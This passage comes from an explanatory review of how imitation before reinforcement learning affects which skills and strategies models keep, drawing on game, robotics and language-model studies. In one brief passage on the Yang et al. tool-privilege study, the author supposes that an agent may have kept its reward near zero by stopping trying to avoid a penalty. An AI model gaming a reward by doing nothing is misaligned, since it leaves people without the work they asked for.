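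RL alone did learn the tasks with a shaped reward, but it solved them differently. Without demonstrations, the hand held its fingers in odd positions, gripped the hammer unnaturally and used its wrist strangely to unlatch the door. With demonstrations, it moved more like a human hand and coped better when the researchers changed the ball's size and mass. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up that applied the method to real hardware, reports that agents in simulation had surpassed the demonstrations while keeping their style.

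This is the clearest sign in the older work that imitation can affect how an agent solves a task after RL. But besides their starting points, the two agents had different rewards, and the demonstrations continued to influence training after RL began. Rajeswaran and colleagues also judged naturalness by eye, since they had no good way to measure it.

### StarCraft needed human games throughout training

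StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar first imitated human games, then trained with RL against a "league" of other agents, including its own past versions. With imitation alone, it ranked above 84% of human players, and the final agent ranked above 99.8%.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) measured how much human data contributed in a simpler setting, with one map, one match-up and at most 10¹⁰ steps of RL. It rated the agents on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

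| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Game's built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Game's built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty towards the imitation agent | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was worse than the easiest bot. Vinyals and colleagues explain why with an example of the lock-in described earlier. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it starts to build aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It is very unlikely to find by chance the long, precise sequence of actions that would make aircraft useful.

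Starting RL from the imitation agent was also not enough, since it added only 84 points to imitation alone. The KL penalty added another 380. The last 140 points came from giving the agent strategies sampled from human games, such as the order in which to construct buildings, and rewarding it for following them. Much of the benefit of human data therefore came from using it during RL, where it kept the agent trying a wide range of human strategies.

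The result for RL without human data comes only from the simplified experiment. According to DeepMind (2019), the full league started only with agents trained by imitation, so there was no 44-day run from random weights for comparison. A longer run might have done better than 149, but we can't say by how much.

### Minecraft, with and without imitation

In Minecraft, players cut down trees, turn the wood into simple tools, and use those to mine materials for better ones. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained an agent to imitate the players in about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos did not record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers first trained a model to infer the key presses from the images. They then used RL to train the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, rewarding it for each item it obtained along the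 way.

Rewards for intermediate items don't help if the agent can't get the first item. Cutting a log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. An agent that tossed a coin at each step to decide whether to attack would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries, while the whole RL run contained about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ frames. Starting from random weights, the agent earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

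Starting from the general imitation model, the agent reached a reward of about 13. It learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but not to smelt the iron. Baker and colleagues think this was because the starting model rarely tried smelting, even when it had the materials. They then added a second, narrower imitation phase on videos from the first minutes of new games. Starting from this "early-game" model, the agent reached a reward of 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes, compared with 12% for human players given the same goal.

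*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later account of the work, notes that players in such early footage consistently make crafting tables and simple tools. It also says that an agent trained with RL from the general model failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. This conflicts with the original results, in which the agent got as far as iron and furnaces.

In preliminary experiments, RL worked better from the early-game version than from a more skilful imitator, a version of the general model that the researchers had trained on recordings of people building a basic house. Before RL, the house-building version made 213 times as many crafting tables as the general model, while the early-game version made 2.5 times as many. The house-building version had also learned to make wooden and stone tools.

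A KL penalty towards the imitation model was again important. Without it, the early-game agent stopped progressing after 100,000 episodes and obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The agent had learned to make a pickaxe by imitation, but it probably forgot how while RL was still teaching it to collect wood, before the skill could earn a reward.

*PLAYER-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) brings the comparison closer to current reasoning models. The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters that takes both images and text. One version imitated 6,044 recordings of people playing games, about 16 hours of play, with written reasoning added by another model. The other version skipped this phase. The researchers then ran RL in 16 small games they had built and used Minecraft to test whether the skills carried over.

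Success in Minecraft rose from 17.67% to 51.67% over 100 RL steps with the imitation phase, and from 12.67% to 16.67% without it. The gap grew from 5 to 35 percentage points. Each success rate comes from only 300 attempts, so the four-point gain without imitation could be chance.

On a larger set of Minecraft tasks, imitation alone raised success only from 9.2% to 10.5%, and 200 steps of RL then raised it to 38.3%. Most of the value of imitation therefore appeared only after RL, plausibly because imitation taught the model the controls. The original model could already click and tap keys to operate a computer, but these games also require holding keys down, turning the camera with relative mouse movements and combining several inputs. During the first 100 RL steps, the share of turns with combined inputs rose from 65% to 93% in the training games, although the model received no reward for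 combining them.

If so, much of the benefit may come from something like learning an answer format, and need not involve a better strategy for playing. Testing a version trained only on the controls would help to separate these two possible sources of the benefit. Success in Minecraft also doesn't show whether the version without imitation failed to learn the training games or learned them in a way that did not transfer.

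### Why a random start worked in Go

A beginner at Go gets plenty of rewards. Even if both players move at random, the game ends when both pass or after 722 moves, and the program can then determine the winner. Two equally weak players each win about half the time, so the rewards vary, unlike the nearly uniform rewards that Razin and colleagues showed leave RL with almost no gradient.

The hand experiments show the same effect within one study. When the reward was for completing the task, random movements sometimes succeeded at turning the pen but never at the other three tasks. RL alone learned only the pen task, and it needed almost 100 times as much practice as RL with demonstrations.

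Self-play also keeps Go at a suitable difficulty because the opponent improves along with the player, whereas hammering a nail or chopping down a tree doesn't get easier for a beginner. But AlphaStar's agents also trained by self-play, and they failed without human data. Two agents can each win about half their games without either learning to use aircraft. StarCraft also has strategies that beat one another in a circle, so an agent can keep changing strategy without getting stronger. It offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with roughly 250 legal moves in a typical Go position.

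AlphaGo Zero also had the advantage of learning from search, which looked for better moves than the network would have chosen on its own. The program added random noise so that it might try any legal move. Together, these loosened the usual limit that RL can reinforce only what the model already samples. This was possible because the rules of Go let a program work out exactly what position follows from each move.

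The length of training also matters. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, but after an hour or two, imitation would still have looked better. The 100 RL steps in the Player-1 comparison covered only 25,600 episodes. Some of the training games showed little improvement until late in the longer runs, so the version without imitation might have caught up with more training. More time would hardly have helped the Minecraft agent with random weights. If it had decided whether to attack by coin toss, it would have needed about 80 million runs of the same length to expect a single log.

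### Language models never start from random behaviour

A language model with random weights would be in an even worse position than that agent. If it chose each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ tries. Pre-training solves this problem before RL begins. So despite its name, R1-Zero is less like AlphaGo Zero than like the general Minecraft model, which had imitated a broad range of human play before RL.

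The most relevant results for reasoning models are those that compare a broadly trained start with one that had an additional, narrower imitation phase. Baker and colleagues got a reward of 13 from the broad start and 25 from the one with the additional phase, and Ouyang and colleagues got success rates of 17% and 52%. But the general Minecraft model almost never tried a step that it needed, and Qwen3.5-9B had to use unfamiliar controls. A language model that already solves a fair share of its training problems in the required format may have much less to gain from the additional phase than one that faces problems it never solves, which is closer to the Minecraft agent that could not smelt iron.

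AlphaGo Zero is a weaker guide to language models. It shows that RL can do without human examples when the opponent improves along with the model and exact rules help it work out which moves will succeed, but a language model usually lacks these advantages. A mathematics problem with a fixed answer does not become harder as the model improves, so developers have to choose problems of suitable difficulty themselves. Ordinary text also has no exact rules for working out which half-finished solution will succeed.

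The results on forgetting may carry over to language models more directly. A model could also lose a skill it learned by imitation if that skill earns no reward until the model has learned something else. The risk depends on the KL penalty and on whether the training problems exercise the skill early enough.

These experiments provide much less evidence about behavioural basins, because most of them measured rewards or wins. The robot hand kept a human style of movement, but demonstrations were still guiding it during RL. AlphaGo Zero discovered corner sequences that humans play and later stopped using some of them. Neither study trained otherwise identical agents to imitate different strategies and then checked which strategies remained after the same RL.

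## Can a little imitation change what reinforcement learning achieves?

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used language models to run much of the comparison that the studies of games and robots lacked. They gave copies of the same model different short imitation phases, trained every copy with the same RL, and counted how often each copy used certain ways of reasoning. They call the imitation phase priming because it is meant to instil chosen behaviours before RL begins.

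### Two models and a number puzzle

The task was Countdown, a game in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Some versions of the game require the player to use every number, which rules out 25 + 3 + 4. Countdown takes hardly any mathematical knowledge, but a player usually has to try several combinations before one works.

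Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models with about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older method related to GRPO. PPO compares each rollout's reward with a second network's prediction, rather than with a group average as GRPO does. A correct answer earned 1 point and a correct format another 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

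The choice of PPO probably doesn't explain these results. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Qwen-2.5-3B reached nearly the same reward on Countdown after 250 steps of PPO (0.567) as after GRPO (0.575). In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, went from about 2% accuracy on Countdown to 38% with GRPO and 37% with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. The studies used different settings, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but unprimed Llama ended well below 60% with all three algorithms.

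To find out why the two models differed, Gandhi and colleagues measured four behaviours. Verification means checking a result, as in "30 + 4 − 3 is 31, not 32". Backtracking means giving up a failed approach and trying another. Subgoal setting means splitting the problem into steps, such as making an 8 first. Backward chaining means reasoning from the target to the given numbers, such as noticing that 32 is 4 × 8, so the other three numbers have to make 8. The last two can be hard to tell apart in this game, since both examples involve making an 8.

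They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to count the separate instances of each behaviour in every solution, with one question per behaviour. Before RL, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times Qwen's size and backtracked little. During RL, Qwen's accuracy, verification and backtracking rose together, while Llama showed little of any of the four behaviours.

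Counts like these can miss a strategy that the model no longer puts into words. At first, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it listed one combination after another until it found the answer, presumably still checking each result but without writing this down. More generally, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that when a language model labels the revisions in a model's reasoning, the trends can be the reverse of those human readers find.

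### What the examples had to contain

Qwen and Llama differ in far more than these four behaviours, so comparing them can't show that the behaviours caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to 1,200 puzzles in each of five styles. One style used only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behaviour, and one used all four. They told Claude not to use any behaviour outside the chosen style. The small models then trained on 1,000 of these solutions for five passes before RL. This was little training compared with the RL run, which covered about 256,000 rollouts (250 steps of 256 puzzles, with four rollouts per puzzle).

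| Llama-3.2-3B's extra training before RL | Result on Countdown after RL |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Solutions with empty reasoning | 30–35% |
| Solutions with filler in place of reasoning | 30–35% |
| Solutions with all four behaviours | level with Qwen or better |
| Wrong solutions with all four behaviours | same as with correct solutions |
| Web mathematics with the behaviours | level with Qwen |
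| Web mathematics with few of the behaviours | limited improvement |

The two control sets tested whether Llama had only needed practice with the answer format or more room before its answer. One set left the space for reasoning empty, and the other filled it with as many placeholder tokens as there were in the solutions with all four behaviours. If either explanation were right, at least one set should have helped Llama, but neither did. Training on empty reasoning even harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had shown before, so a short imitation phase can also remove a useful habit.

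Llama gained as much from wrong solutions as from correct ones, as long as the solutions showed the behaviours. This is consistent with the imitation loss, which doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right. A failed Countdown solution can still show how to try a combination, notice that it misses the target, and try another. Once Llama does this regularly, some of its own attempts will hit the target, and RL can reinforce those. The result extends earlier work in which models learned from corrupted examples of reasoning.

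All five styles included backtracking, so we can't tell whether verification alone, for example, would have been enough. Backtracking seemed to matter most, though. After Llama had imitated all four behaviours, RL made backtracking and verification more frequent, and backward chaining and subgoal setting less frequent. But when the examples had combined backtracking with only one of those last two, that behaviour persisted through RL.

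So what happened to a behaviour depended partly on which others the model had learned. One possible reason is that planning ahead adds little in such small puzzles once a model is good at trying and checking. Half of the puzzles had three numbers and half had four. Using each number once, a model can write at most 192 expressions with three numbers and 7,680 with four, and many of these are equivalent. A model that quickly tries plausible combinations may therefore do well without working backwards from the target. Studies that control which strategies a model has available can test this more directly.

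Priming on Countdown might also teach Llama how to play one game rather than how to reason in general. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained it further on mathematical web pages from OpenWebMath. They used Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger version of their Qwen model, to search these pages for the four behaviours, and found that backtracking and verification were rare. They then built two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from pages that showed the behaviours and one from pages that showed very little of them, and used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama improved about as much as Qwen after training on the first set, but not after training on the second.

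This makes it less likely that Llama only needed examples of Countdown. But it is not quite a test of natural web text, because Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote the text as thoughts, with instructions to include the target behaviours in the first set and no such instructions for the second. Llama may therefore have learned partly from how a stronger model reasons, not just from how people write about mathematics.

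### How much depends on the puzzle?

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours help determine how much a model improves through RL. The evidence for this is good for Llama on Countdown, because the copies went through the same RL and differed only in their earlier training. In places they also call the behaviours necessary, which is harder to defend. Unprimed Llama rose from a low score to about 30% with hardly any of them. Training also lasted only 250 steps, which is too short to tell whether a model will never find a strategy or needs more time. And because Countdown mostly rewards trial and error, examples of backtracking come close to instructions for playing it.

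The priming experiments also lacked a useful control, a set of clear, correct solutions that went straight to the answer. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included one. Its example solutions were written by a search program, which let the researchers choose how many wrong turns each one contained. On a harder version of Countdown with four to six numbers, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 37.6% after RL if the examples had no wrong turns and 63.0% if they had one. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the figures were 38.9% and 69.7%. Correct solutions with backtracking therefore helped more than correct solutions without it, even for the Qwen family, which already backtracked on its own.

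Examples with backtracking did not help on every task. Cai and colleagues also tested three models on Arc-1D, a set of puzzles about finding the rule that transforms a one-dimensional grid. All three did best with examples that had no wrong turns. Llama reached 91.5% with these examples and between 82.6% and 87.2% with backtracking. On Sudoku, the hardest of the three tasks, examples with five or ten wrong turns gave the best results. Backtracking seems to help when a task requires a search and to hurt when the model can go straight to the answer.

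Which behaviours are worth measuring depends on the task. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied the same four-part scheme to other models, but backward chaining was not relevant to its problems, so it measured enumeration (going through all the possible cases) instead.

Cai and colleagues also tested a much simpler kind of imitation on a wider range of tasks. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by RL, separately for each task, and collected short solutions from the resulting models. They then trained the original model on the correct ones and ran RL again. On nearly all the tasks, this did better than RL alone with the same number of training steps. The gains were mostly modest, and the method couldn't be used on Sudoku because the first round of RL produced no correct solutions to imitate. The comparison also doesn't count the computation used in the first RL run. The same is true of DeepSeek's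 R1, which was trained on examples from R1-Zero.

A model may not need an imitation phase to start searching. In a blog post, Sharma describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown with GRPO. With ordinary instructions to reason step by step, the model wrote fewer than two sentences per puzzle on average, and its reward levelled off at about 0.4. Sharma then added one worked example to the prompt, in which the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. The model immediately began to write about 13 sentences per puzzle, and its reward was about 0.8 after the same 256 steps of RL.

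The longer solutions appeared before the first update, so the prompt could not have taught Llama a new skill by changing its weights. The model could evidently already search this way but rarely did without an example. For RL, the example in the prompt had much the same effect as priming, since it made a rare strategy common enough to reinforce. This result comes from one configuration tested by one author, with a larger model than Gandhi and colleagues used. It still suggests that priming sometimes brings out behaviour the model already has rather than teaching it something new.

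### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

Other base models show similar habits without any example to copy. In a pilot study at Sea AI Lab, described in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition problems from MATH and searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck", "rethink" and "let's try again". They left out "wait" because it doesn't reliably indicate reflection. Models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families all used such phrases before any RL, Qwen2.5 most often, while Llama-3.1-8B used none. This matches the difference that Gandhi and colleagues found between the smaller Qwen and Llama models.

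A follow-up paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), found reflective phrases in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. So the "aha moment" in which R1-Zero seemed to learn to reconsider its own work probably involved a habit that its base model already had. RL made the habit more frequent, but R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it.

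Much of the reflection in base models didn't help. In examples from Liu and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B sometimes corrected a mistake, but at other times it replaced a right answer with a wrong one or kept reconsidering without finishing. In the answers of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases appeared in wrong solutions. Counting such phrases is therefore a poor way to measure how well a model can correct itself. This doesn't prove that reflection caused the errors, since a model may reflect more when a problem is hard.

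Liu and colleagues suggest that RL turns this superficial reflection into effective reflection. If so, RL would be refining a strategy in the strict sense. Testing this would require comparing the success rates of reflective attempts on the same problems before and after RL, adjusting for how hard each problem is.

Large gains are also possible without visible reflection. Kou and colleagues examined 18 RL runs that started from base models which hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. In one of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 16.9% to 76.0% without writing it once in the sampled answers. Other openings such as "hold on" and "let me check" did not replace it.

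Imitation had a much stronger effect on wording. Of 14 models that had imitated reasoning traces and whose base models did not use "wait", 13 adopted it. RL doesn't always preserve such wording. In one experiment by Kou and colleagues, GRPO erased the word after an imitation phase had introduced it. The 17 models may still have checked their work in other ways. But these results mean that a model can learn a teacher's wording without learning its skill, and that it doesn't need the wording to get much better at mathematics.

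### Teaching the format or teaching the strategy

An imitation phase can teach a model a format, such as putting its answer between the right tags or writing a valid command for a software tool, or it can teach a strategy for finding the answer. Either can make an RL run succeed that would otherwise fail, but only teaching a strategy directly affects how the model solves problems.

A reward with separate parts can help distinguish learning the answer format from learning to solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown with GRPO, an answer earned 0 if the grading program could not read it, 0.1 if it was readable but wrong, and 1 if it was correct. For the first 88 steps, the model mainly learned to earn the 0.1 by finishing before the token limit and putting its answer between the right tags. Its responses became much shorter during these steps, then grew longer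 again as the model tried more combinations and solved more puzzles. Teaching the format before RL might have shortened the first stage without teaching the model anything about Countdown.

Format explains little of the gap between the Llama models that Gandhi and colleagues trained. Without priming, Llama already got about 30% of the puzzles right, so it could give readable answers. The control sets with empty or filler reasoning also gave it practice in answering, but hardly helped. Sudoku is an even clearer case. When Cai and colleagues ran RL without an imitation phase, the reward stayed at 0.1, the bonus for a correct format, so the model had learned to format its answers but not to solve the puzzles.

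In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wanted to train AI agents not to use software tools with more access than a task requires, such as an administrator's override for a routine change. When they ran GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, directly on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the reward quickly fell to nearly zero and stayed there. When they first trained the model to imitate 1,994 examples of tool use, the reward during GRPO rose steadily almost to its maximum.

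Yang and colleagues suspect that the untrained model struggled to write valid tool calls and stay coherent over several turns, so RL had too few successes to learn from. They did not measure how many calls were invalid, and the same model could call tools in their test benchmark, so it was probably not completely unable to do so. Another possible explanation is that their reward encouraged the model to do very little. An agent lost a point if it used a high-access tool before trying the others, but earned 0.1 for a failed attempt that avoided such tools. An agent that stopped trying could therefore keep its reward near zero without risking the penalty.

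Even if format was the main problem, we can't tell from the successful run whether teaching format alone would have solved it. The examples also demonstrated the desired strategy of comparing the access that different tools require and retrying after a temporary error. A third run could separate the effects of format and strategy by starting from examples with valid calls but no particular preference between tools.

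*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) compares RL with and without imitation on another task with a strict format. A language model reads a description of a business process and writes a structured file, which a program converts into a diagram. In the main setup, the reward is −1 if the program can't convert the file. Otherwise, it is the average of three scores between 0 and 1, which measure whether the diagram follows the rules of its notation, how readable it is, and how closely it matches a reference diagram.

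After RL, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.926 for following the rules if it had first imitated example diagrams, and 0.664 if it had not. Rombach and colleagues think that without imitation, its attempts were all about equally poor, so comparing them gave RL little useful information. The RL algorithm, a variant of GRPO, also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 0.60, 0.61, 0.61 and 0.62 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80. If the small differences in the first group are mostly chance, the update reinforces a lucky attempt as strongly as one that is really better.

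Without imitation, Llama's diagrams ended up with similar structures that broke many of the rules. This explains its low score better than unreadable files do, because the score covers only valid files. RL without imitation still produced valid files for 88 of the 105 test descriptions, compared with 36 for imitation without RL and 102 for the two together, so Llama learned much of the format through RL.

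After RL, the larger Qwen 2.5 14B scored about the same for rules and readability with or without the imitation phase. Its diagrams matched the reference slightly less well with imitation (0.567) than without it (0.601). Rombach and colleagues suggest that the examples may have narrowed the range of diagrams the model explored.

They call imitation indispensable for Llama, but their other runs make this doubtful. The table shows Llama's score for following the rules under all six versions of the reward, with the number of valid files in brackets.

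| Reward | With imitation | Without imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.926 (102) | 0.664 (88) |
| Equal weights, second implementation | 0.869 (101) | 0.839 (39) |
| Equal weights, no penalty for invalid files | 0.917 (99) | 0.850 (76) |
| More weight on the rules | 0.662 (82) | 0.769 (26) |
| More weight on readability | 0.871 (82) | 0.836 (83) |
| More weight on matching the reference | 0.801 (38) | 0.867 (93) |

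The first two rows use mathematically identical rewards, but their scores without imitation differ by 0.175. Chance or small differences in the code can therefore account for a large part of the gap in the first row. Imitation led to a higher score in four of the six rows and to more valid files in four. It often helped Llama, but it was not always needed for a good result and did not always prevent a poor one.

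Rombach and colleagues also forced the trained models to write well-formed files during testing. This somewhat increased the number of valid files from the weaker models, but their diagrams were still poor. Because the researchers applied the constraint only after training, we still don't know whether RL without imitation would have gone better if every rollout had been well-formed from the start.

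## Which strategy survives when a model has several?

Priming gave Llama a way of solving puzzles that it had rarely used before. Many models begin RL with several strategies for the same problem, because their training data came from many writers and models. To see what RL does with these strategies, researchers need to know what the model learned beforehand, which is hard when developers don't publish their training data. Two groups got around this by choosing the example solutions their models trained on.

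### Three formats for the same problem

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained small language models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters from scratch. The training data combined general mathematical documents with up to three sets of solved problems, each in a recognisable format. For example, one problem might be to work out how many crayons Martha has if she starts with 18, loses half of them and buys 20 more.

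- A solution in the style of TinyGSM is a Python function with a fixed name. It repeats the question in a note at the top and returns 29.
- A solution in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 announces that it will use Python, then puts a few lines of code between special tags.
- A solution in the style of OpenMathInstruct2 works out the answer in ordinary prose.

These differ partly in strategy and partly only in format. The grading program runs any code the model writes, so Python does the arithmetic in both code formats, while a model that answers in prose has to do the arithmetic itself. The two code formats differ mainly in layout and in which model wrote the examples.

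Zhao and colleagues then ran PPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rewarding only correct answers. A 150-million-parameter model that had learned all three formats switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's within the first epoch (one pass through the training problems), which was also when its accuracy rose fastest. Its pass@64 fell slightly by the end, as it did in the language models that Nguyen and colleagues trained.

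RL may have led to TinyGSM's format because that format was usually the most accurate for models of this size. It didn't have to be the most common format before RL. One model had gone through OpenMathInstruct1 four times during pre-training and used that dataset's format in 62% of answers, compared with 28% for TinyGSM's, but RL still shifted it to TinyGSM's format within an epoch.

The team trained another model with eight passes through OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four. Before RL, this model used the formats in similar proportions to the four-pass model, and TinyGSM's format was again more accurate. But RL shifted this model to OpenMathInstruct1's format. Accuracy fell during the switch and again near the end of training, and ended up lower than the four-pass model's. In both cases, GRPO led to the same format as PPO, so the result is less likely to be a fluke of one RL run.

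The two-strategy model described earlier can't explain this, because in that model the strategy with the higher success rate always gains. One possible explanation is that the language model memorised some of the solutions in OpenMathInstruct1, which was partly based on GSM8K's training questions and which it went through eight times. RL rewarded answers to those training questions, while Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on the test questions, so OpenMathInstruct1's format could have earned more reward during training than its test accuracy suggests. TinyGSM drew on the same training questions, but the model went through it only once. The experiment did not test this explanation.

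Model size also affected which format won. After pre-training on all three sets, the 1-billion-parameter model shifted to prose during RL, although prose had been its least common format and TinyGSM's format had been more accurate. It still finished with a higher score than the smaller model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to answer correctly in prose. If so, prose may have won because it had more room to improve during RL, which would not have been predictable from its initial share or accuracy.

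With a larger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001), the 150-million-parameter model still preferred TinyGSM's format but kept giving some answers in prose. Its pass@1 was about as high as before, and its pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the penalty made little difference compared with 0.001. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty suggests that even 0.01 is too weak to keep a less successful format in use for long. If one format succeeds 10 percentage points more often than another, its odds can grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The model may therefore have kept using prose on questions where both formats did about equally well, or training may have stopped before the change was complete. With GRPO, which applied the penalty differently, the larger coefficient did not prevent convergence on a single format.

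RL also did more than choose between formats. PPO improved the accuracy of a model that had learned from TinyGSM alone, without the general documents. Several of the larger models improved on MATH-500, a set of harder problems that they had not practised during RL. One that had learned from TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 rose from 33.4% to 43.6%. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4.5 classify the errors that RL had corrected, and most involved misreading the question or faulty algebra or logic, rather than arithmetic slips.

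### How quickly does the better strategy take over?

A simple form of RL samples solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. If strategy A succeeds at rate a and strategy B at rate b, each round of filtering multiplies the odds that the model uses A rather than B by a/b. If A is twice as reliable as B, those odds double each round.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, created almost exactly this situation. The task was to determine whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the example solutions were long and kept a running tally after each bit, while the rest gave only the answer. The models learned the long method but could not learn to give the correct answer directly. After imitation, they used the long method a quarter of the time and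 got those answers right. The rest of the time they guessed, with a 50% chance of being right. Their accuracy on sampled answers was therefore 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%.

One round of filtering raises the share of long solutions from 25% to 40% (25/62.5). The next three rounds raise it to 57%, 73% and 84%. Before RL, the models gave short answers and did no better than chance when they always chose the most probable next token. After a small amount of RL, they reached 100% accuracy and wrote all 50 steps. Several RL algorithms, including GRPO, gave this result.

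RL worked only if the model had already learned the rarer method properly. If RL began too soon, the answers sometimes became longer without becoming reliable. In another task, three models trained on examples of seven-digit multiplication, only 10% of which showed the working. None of the models learned to use the working during imitation, so RL could not succeed.

The same calculation may help explain a weaker result in *Echo Chamber*. Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, a version of this filtering that restarts from the original model in every round. After three rounds, the models produced one format only somewhat more often than the others. If one format is 1.3 times as accurate as another, three rounds of filtering multiply the odds of the model using it by only 2.2. Zhao and colleagues attribute the slow change to the restarts, and both explanations could be right.

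With three or more strategies, the best one can fall further behind a weaker one before it wins. Suppose the best strategy succeeds 90% of the time but accounts for only 5% of attempts. A second strategy succeeds 70% of the time and accounts for 25%, and the remaining attempts succeed 20% of the time. Average accuracy is then 36%. Plain policy gradient raises a strategy's logit (the network's unnormalised score for it) in proportion to its share of attempts multiplied by its success rate minus the average. That gives 0.05 × 0.54 = 0.027 for the best strategy and 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.085 for the second, so the gap between them widens. The best strategy starts to catch up only after the second accounts for most attempts and average accuracy is close to 70%.

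Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that without a KL penalty, and if success rates stay fixed, the best strategy wins quickly when the model's average accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every other strategy. If another strategy's success rate is above that average, the best strategy still wins eventually, but the proven upper bound on the time this takes grows extremely fast as the best strategy's initial share shrinks. They call this slow period the entanglement stage. A run that stops during it would leave the model with the second-best strategy.

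Chen and colleagues also compared language models before and after PPO on simple Countdown puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems. RL made the models use strategies with higher success rates more often. The researchers measured a strategy's success rate by giving the model the opening of a solution that used it and letting the model finish. Sometimes these rates hardly changed after RL. This was clearest on Countdown, so nearly all of the improvement there seems to have come from the models choosing better strategies more often. DeepSeek's V3 model identified the strategies in two of the three kinds of task, and Chen and colleagues say that its categories need further validation.

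As in the two-strategy model, reward doesn't favor one strategy over another when both are equally reliable. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the same for individual solutions. Once a model gives only correct answers, its reward doesn't depend on how often it uses each one.

### Working forwards and backwards

In all these experiments, a single strategy could be best for every problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) designed a task in which the better strategy depends on the problem. The task uses only the numbers from 0 to 10, which wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 1 is 0 and 2 − 3 is 10 (this system is called the finite field GF(11)). Each problem also replaces the numbers with arbitrary symbols, to make it harder for the model to use arithmetic it already knows.

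In one problem, e8 means 3, e4 means 1 and e7 means 10. Someone takes an unknown number x, adds e8 and then adds e4. The result is e8. What is x?

- To solve it backwards, start from the result, 3, and undo each step. Subtracting 1 gives 2, and subtracting 3 gives 10. The answer is e7.
- To solve it forwards, start from x and apply each step. This gives x + 3, then x + 4. Since x + 4 has to equal 3, x is 10, and the answer is again e7.

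Both methods are easy when the problem has only two additions. But longer problems include multiplications, and someone working forwards from an unknown starting number has to carry an expression such as 5x + 7 through every step and then solve an equation. Working backwards needs only one number at a time. When the problem gives the starting number and asks for the result, working backwards is the method that requires algebra. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call these evaluation problems, and the ones with an unknown starting number inversion problems.

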